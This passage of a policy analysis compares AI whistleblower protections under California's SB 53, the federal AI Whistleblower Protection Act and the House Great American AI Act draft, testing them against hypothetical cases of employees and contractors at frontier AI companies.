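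LawAI is also right that any employee may report a breach of SB 53. Section 1102.5 already protected employees who report lawbreaking, and that protection covers reports that a company has violated SB 53's new requirements. Under the July text, the new whistleblower section "does not impair or limit the applicability of Section 1102.5", and LawAI cites the corresponding clause in the signed law. An employee's duties therefore affect their protection only when they report a danger that doesn't involve lawbreaking. San Francisco Public Press misses this when it lists only employees "in a narrow safety role" as protected.

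Employees may find it hard to know whether they are covered. LawAI thinks the definition probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to the few who handle catastrophic risks. It is also unclear whether security staff are covered. The definition that LawAI quotes includes theft of model weights that causes a loss of property, which would cover many people who protect a company's systems, but the Assembly committee's summary mentions only death or bodily injury. Until a court decides, an employee who is unsure would be safer reporting a breach of SB 53, if there is one, than a danger that breaks no law.

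### A contractor who finds a weapons risk

SB 53 doesn't protect an outside tester hired by a company who finds that its model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, even though this is one of the dangers the law was written for. The Assembly committee's September analysis acknowledged that the bill no longer protected third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect them either, because it covers only employees. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few would want to risk their livelihood on that argument.

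The July text would have protected an individual contractor from retaliation. If the tester came from an outside firm, the text would also have barred the developer from using a contract to prevent the firm or its staff from reporting. That provision didn't forbid retaliation against the firm, so the developer could still have stopped hiring it.

The exclusion of contractors matters because, as LawAI notes, frontier companies often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. A contractor who reports a flaw found during this work lacks the protection SB 53 would give a covered employee for the same report.

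### A safety employee who foresees tens of millions of dollars in damage

If a member of the safety team expects a model to commit about $40 million of fraud, with no deaths or injuries, SB 53 doesn't protect a report about it. The employee is covered, but the danger is far below the $1 billion threshold. The anonymous internal channel that the law requires doesn't have to accept the report either. This gap predates the September amendments, since the April version had the same $1 billion figure. SB 1047 set its damage threshold at $500 million.

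The answer could change if the $40 million were an expected loss, for example from a 2 percent chance of a single incident that causes $2 billion in damage. This risk could qualify because the definition concerns how large the harm might be and whether the risk is "foreseeable and material", and sets no minimum probability. An employee who reports such a risk would do well to describe the worst plausible incident rather than the expected loss.

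The employee could also report the company for breaking SB 53, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework. But those frameworks cover catastrophic risks, so a company could mishandle a $40 million problem without breaching its framework.

### An engineer who learns that the company misstated its test results

SB 53 bans a company from publishing false results from its tests for weapons risks. If an engineer outside the safety team discovers such results and reports them, section 1102.5 therefore protects the engineer. LawAI considers this a real advance, because employees now have legal protection when they correct a company's public claims about frontier safety, although only if they do so by telling the authorities.

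The false results have to concern catastrophic risk or, at a large frontier developer, compliance with its safety framework. Inflated scores on a coding test wouldn't breach SB 53. The law also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption may protect the company but shouldn't defeat the engineer's claim, because the engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law.

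The engineer still has fewer rights than a colleague on the safety team. The new ban on contracts that prevent reporting applies only to covered employees. The law also requires an anonymous internal channel only for covered employees, though LawAI thinks other employees can most likely use the channel to report violations.

### Remedies and the first year

A company that breaks SB 53's transparency rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliating against a whistleblower at $10,000 per violation, which would hardly deter a company with over $500 million in revenue. SB 1047 used the same Labor Code fine, and here too it may not apply when the whistleblower reported a danger that breaks no law.

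A lawsuit could cost a company more. LawAI says that a whistleblower who sues would be entitled to damages and a court order. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, however, says that the law provides no compensatory or punitive damages and no proper deadline for bringing a claim, and predicts expensive litigation over what employees can recover. The new section itself provides for attorney's fees and court orders, so a claim for damages would have to rest on other state law. Such a claim would be easier for the engineer, whose report concerns lawbreaking, than for a safety employee who reports a lawful danger.

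A covered employee may use the internal channel in good faith, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they had reasonable cause for their concern. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under the new section if the company punishes them.

A protected report might not lead to action. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a company hasn't broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The Attorney General may pass reports to other parts of government. The AI Whistleblower Initiative called it "critical" to give the office that runs the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline the technical capacity to evaluate complex claims about AI risk.

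The protections took effect in January 2026. On 26 January, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, of which it counted only OpenAI as large. The number may have been higher, since a company can pass the computing threshold without announcing it. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic described itself as one of the developers the bill would govern.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of anonymised and combined whistleblower reports. It will cover reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed, so it may leave out a report from someone like the engineer. It also won't count concerns that employees raised only inside their companies or with federal authorities. A low number in the first summary would therefore be weak evidence that employees had seen few dangers.

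## The wider test in the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would fill two of the gaps in SB 53. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53, but Congress has not passed it.

### What a worker could report

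The bill protects reports of "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations". An AI security vulnerability is any security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology "by theft or other means", even if no one has done so. The technology has to be at or near the state of the art, so a lapse that exposed only an outdated model wouldn't count.

An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A company can therefore commit an AI violation without breaking any law, for example by releasing a dangerous model with safeguards that its own staff consider useless.

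Read literally, the bill protects reports of a company's failure to respond to a danger, but not reports of the danger itself. A tester who tells a manager about a newly discovered danger has no failure to report yet. Raqda Sayidali, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch described the bill in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 as protecting employees who disclose a danger. A court might well agree, since it would be odd to protect the second warning but not the first. Congress could easily remove the doubt.

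The words "substantial and specific" also exclude some reports. Bullock and Arnold think fears of "highly speculative future harms" will probably not qualify. An employee worried about what the company's models might do in five years would therefore have a weaker claim than one who has a test result.

The bill covers any employer engaged in commerce, not only frontier developers, so a hospital that uses a diagnostic model would have the same duty not to retaliate as OpenAI. It excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors.

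### Where the test comes from

Congress wrote the phrase "substantial and specific danger" into the law protecting federal employees in 1978, and strengthened that law in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The law covers dangers to public health or safety, and Grassley's bill adds national security. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a case about a police chief who had warned that too few officers were patrolling federal parkland, a federal appeals court said that whether a danger is substantial and specific depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Those criteria seem reasonable for AI too, although experts often disagree about how likely a new model is to cause harm.

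Some states apply the same phrase to private companies. Until 2022, New York's general whistleblower law usually protected private employees only if they reported a violation of law that also created such a danger, so the phrase made that law narrower. The legislature then made lawbreaking and danger separate grounds for protection. Illinois added the danger test to its general law, effective January 2025. Tech Policy Press mentions only New York as an exception to the usual rule that a report must concern lawbreaking. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) more accurately refers to "a few states".

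The RAISE Act, the New York law on frontier AI safety that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has no whistleblower protections of its own, so AI employees in the state rely on this general law. The omission matters less because New York employees could already report a wider range of dangers than SB 53 allows. The federal bill would bring a similar test to California.

### Who would have protection, and where they could report

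The original bill defines a "covered individual" to include current and former independent contractors, as Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Sen. Chris Coons's office, mentions only "current and former AI employees", and the National Whistleblower Center likewise describes protection for employees and former employees. Tech Policy Press implies that contractors gained protection only in a later version.

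However, an "employer" under the bill is someone who pays the worker, so an unpaid outside tester has no employer and is not protected. Someone who works for a testing firm is protected against the firm, but the developer could apparently still stop hiring the firm. Ganz and Koch recommend that whistleblower laws protect "persons" instead of "individuals", which would also allow a firm to make a claim.

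A covered worker could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, the worker could go to a supervisor or anyone with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The bill also protects people who testify or help with an investigation. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or campaign groups. Ganz and Koch don't ask for that protection because they consider it unprecedented in the United States, though international best practice allows it in grave cases.

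### Complaints, courts and contracts

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, which would apply the procedures from an aviation whistleblower law and the same burden of proof as SB 53. If the department didn't reach a final decision within 180 days, and the worker hadn't caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury trial.

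The bill generally allows a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the worker learns the relevant facts. But it also adopts the procedures of the aviation law, which gives workers only 90 days to complain to the department. A worker who waits four months to complain may therefore lose the right to sue as well.

Under the federal bill, a worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. These remedies are clearer than those in SB 53, where workers must rely on other state law to claim damages. The federal bill has no separate fine for companies, and Luskin notes that it offers whistleblowers no financial awards.

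No contract could waive these rights or force a worker into arbitration before seeking relief. Bullock and Arnold value this clause because even a weak threat to sue over a nondisclosure agreement like OpenAI's can keep people quiet. Sen. Chuck Grassley described its effect more modestly in remarks published by his office, saying the legislation was not about "upending any non-disclosure agreements". Both descriptions can be right, because an agreement would still bind the worker on everything except protected reports.

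Protection is less certain when a report discloses trade secrets. The bill protects a "lawful act" of reporting but grants no immunity from trade secret claims, and the existing federal immunity covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. A company could argue that an employee acted unlawfully by giving a regulator confidential test results that showed a danger but no violation of law. The sponsors are unlikely to want this argument to succeed, but an explicit immunity, which Ganz and Koch recommend, would rule it out.

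### The three cases under the federal test

The bill would most benefit a contractor who discovers that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. If the developer pays the contractor directly and releases the model without fixing the problem, the bill would forbid the developer from ending the contract in retaliation for the contractor reporting this.

It's less clear that the bill would help the safety employee who foresees $40 million of fraud. The bill has no dollar threshold, but the danger has to be to public safety, public health or national security, and a purely financial loss may not be any of these. Bullock and Arnold's example of damage in the tens of millions fits the wording much better because it involves cyberattacks that also cripple critical infrastructure. If people were already using the model for fraud, the employee could report a violation of federal law,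 since the definition doesn't require the company itself to be the offender, but a prediction of fraud is not yet a violation. SB 53 is clearer about very large financial losses, because damage of over $1 billion can count even if nobody gets hurt.

The bill would give the engineer who learns that the company misstated its test results the same rights as a colleague on the safety team. But the false statement breaches a state law, SB 53, and the bill covers only violations of federal law. The engineer would have to point to a federal offence, such as misleading investors, or argue that hiding a dangerous result was a failure to respond to the danger. The second argument looks strong for weapons tests. If the company had only exaggerated how well it followed its safety framework, section 1102.5 would be the safer choice.

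Another federal bill might help the engineer. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Rep. Jan Schakowsky's office, announced the bill. It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at workplaces under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.

Luskin wants the definition of an AI violation to include breaches of a company's own safety procedures, citing reports that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. Under the current wording, an employee could report rushed testing only by connecting it to a particular danger or a federal offence, which is difficult when the complaint is that the company didn't test properly for dangers.

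### Three gaps

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch call Grassley's bill the strongest of the federal proposals, but they want Congress to fix three problems. One is that the bill doesn't stop companies from writing agreements that appear to forbid reporting. An employee may not know that such an agreement is unenforceable, or may not want to test that in court. An SEC rule prohibits merely imposing one, and a case under that rule led to an $18 million penalty in fiscal year 2024. California's SB 53 already bans such contracts for covered employees.

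The article also proposes protecting unpaid researchers and red-teamers. A company can punish them by suspending their accounts, which may end their research. The article concedes that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to cut someone off. A court would have to distinguish those cases from retaliation, and it would not have the performance reviews and personnel files that help in disputes over dismissals. The change may still be worth making, but it is less "modest" than the article suggests.

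The last problem is equity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch think it is unclear whether a court would treat taking back an employee's shares as retaliation, or would dismiss the value of shares in a private company as speculative. The bill's ban on discriminating "in any other manner", which extends to post-employment terms, seems broad enough to cover taking back shares, but valuing them is harder. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If back pay included equity, doubling it would give such an engineer about $1.1 million for each year out of work, compared with roughly $480,000 to $620,000 without equity. There is a strong case for adding a sentence to the bill, which could settle the question.

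### Bipartisan support and state AI laws

The bill began with three Republican sponsors, Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the House companion. Coons's office listed endorsements from whistleblower organisations and AI policy groups, including Encode AI, but none from AI companies. Grassley presented the bill as compatible with pro-business views, calling the government "legitimately a referee within the free enterprise system".

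Obernolte's support stands out because, according to Bullock and Arnold, he was also the "driving force" behind a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed that proposal as part of a budget bill on 22 May 2025, a week after Grassley introduced the whistleblower bill. The two positions are fairly compatible. Whistleblower protection gives the federal government information without imposing safety standards on companies, and Obernolte called it a matter of national security, according to Capitol Releases. Someone who wants Congress to replace state rules also has a reason to show that Congress can act on AI risks.

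But the bill's supporters did not generally want to override state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the proposal from the budget bill, and all six of the whistleblower bill's original sponsors voted for it. Because the vote was nearly unanimous, their votes are weak evidence of how strongly each of them felt. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, is a clearer example. It joined the coalition behind Grassley's bill, according to Capitol Releases, and has strongly opposed Obernolte's later attempt to limit state laws. Grassley's bill contains no clause overriding state law.

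In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial pushback from industry, and no major campaign against the bill has become public since. This is only weak evidence that companies accept it, because they have little reason to fight a bill that isn't moving. The California trade associations that found "specific and substantial danger" too subjective in SB 53 would have more to object to in the federal bill, which doesn't limit the phrase to catastrophic risks.

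### Progress in Congress

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. More than a year later, in June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the referral as the latest action, and there was no public sign of a hearing or committee vote by early December. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he can't schedule a hearing or vote on the bill himself. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

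In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried another route, proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Tech Policy Press considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Many proposed amendments don't get that far, though. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July lists several others to the same bill that the Senate "ordered to lie on the table", where an amendment stays unless a senator calls it up. It isn't clear whether the whistleblower amendment received a vote.

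### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte worked with a new Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, on a much larger proposal. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported on 4 June that they had released a discussion draft that would override some state laws. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) copies most of Grassley's bill, including its coverage of contractors, its remedies and its ban on waivers. But it drops the protection for reports of security vulnerabilities and limits AI violations to breaches of federal law.

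The draft keeps the danger test through a cross-reference. It protects "any other lawful disclosure" under the statute for federal employees, which covers disclosures of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. This wording could be too narrow or too broad. A company could argue that the statute covers only government staff, so a private employee can't make a disclosure "under" it. If a court rejected that argument, the draft might protect private workers who report gross mismanagement or waste unrelated to AI. Copying the danger test from Grassley's bill would avoid both problems.

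In other respects the draft would give employees more to report. It would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it would ban knowingly false statements about catastrophic risk in their reports on new models. Breaking these rules would violate federal law, so the engineer with the misstated test results would have a much simpler claim. The draft would also partly meet Luskin's request, because a large developer that ignored its own published framework would be breaking the law.

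In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still enforce general laws, including section 1102.5 and the whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois. SB 53's whistleblower section is harder to classify, since it regulates employment but only at companies that develop frontier models. The draft's whistleblower section has no expiry date, but its safety duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Employees could then still have the right to report violations, but fewer acts would count as violations.

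ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass because parts of the industry and House Democratic leaders opposed it as a whole. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". It was still a draft in August, and in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a rival framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
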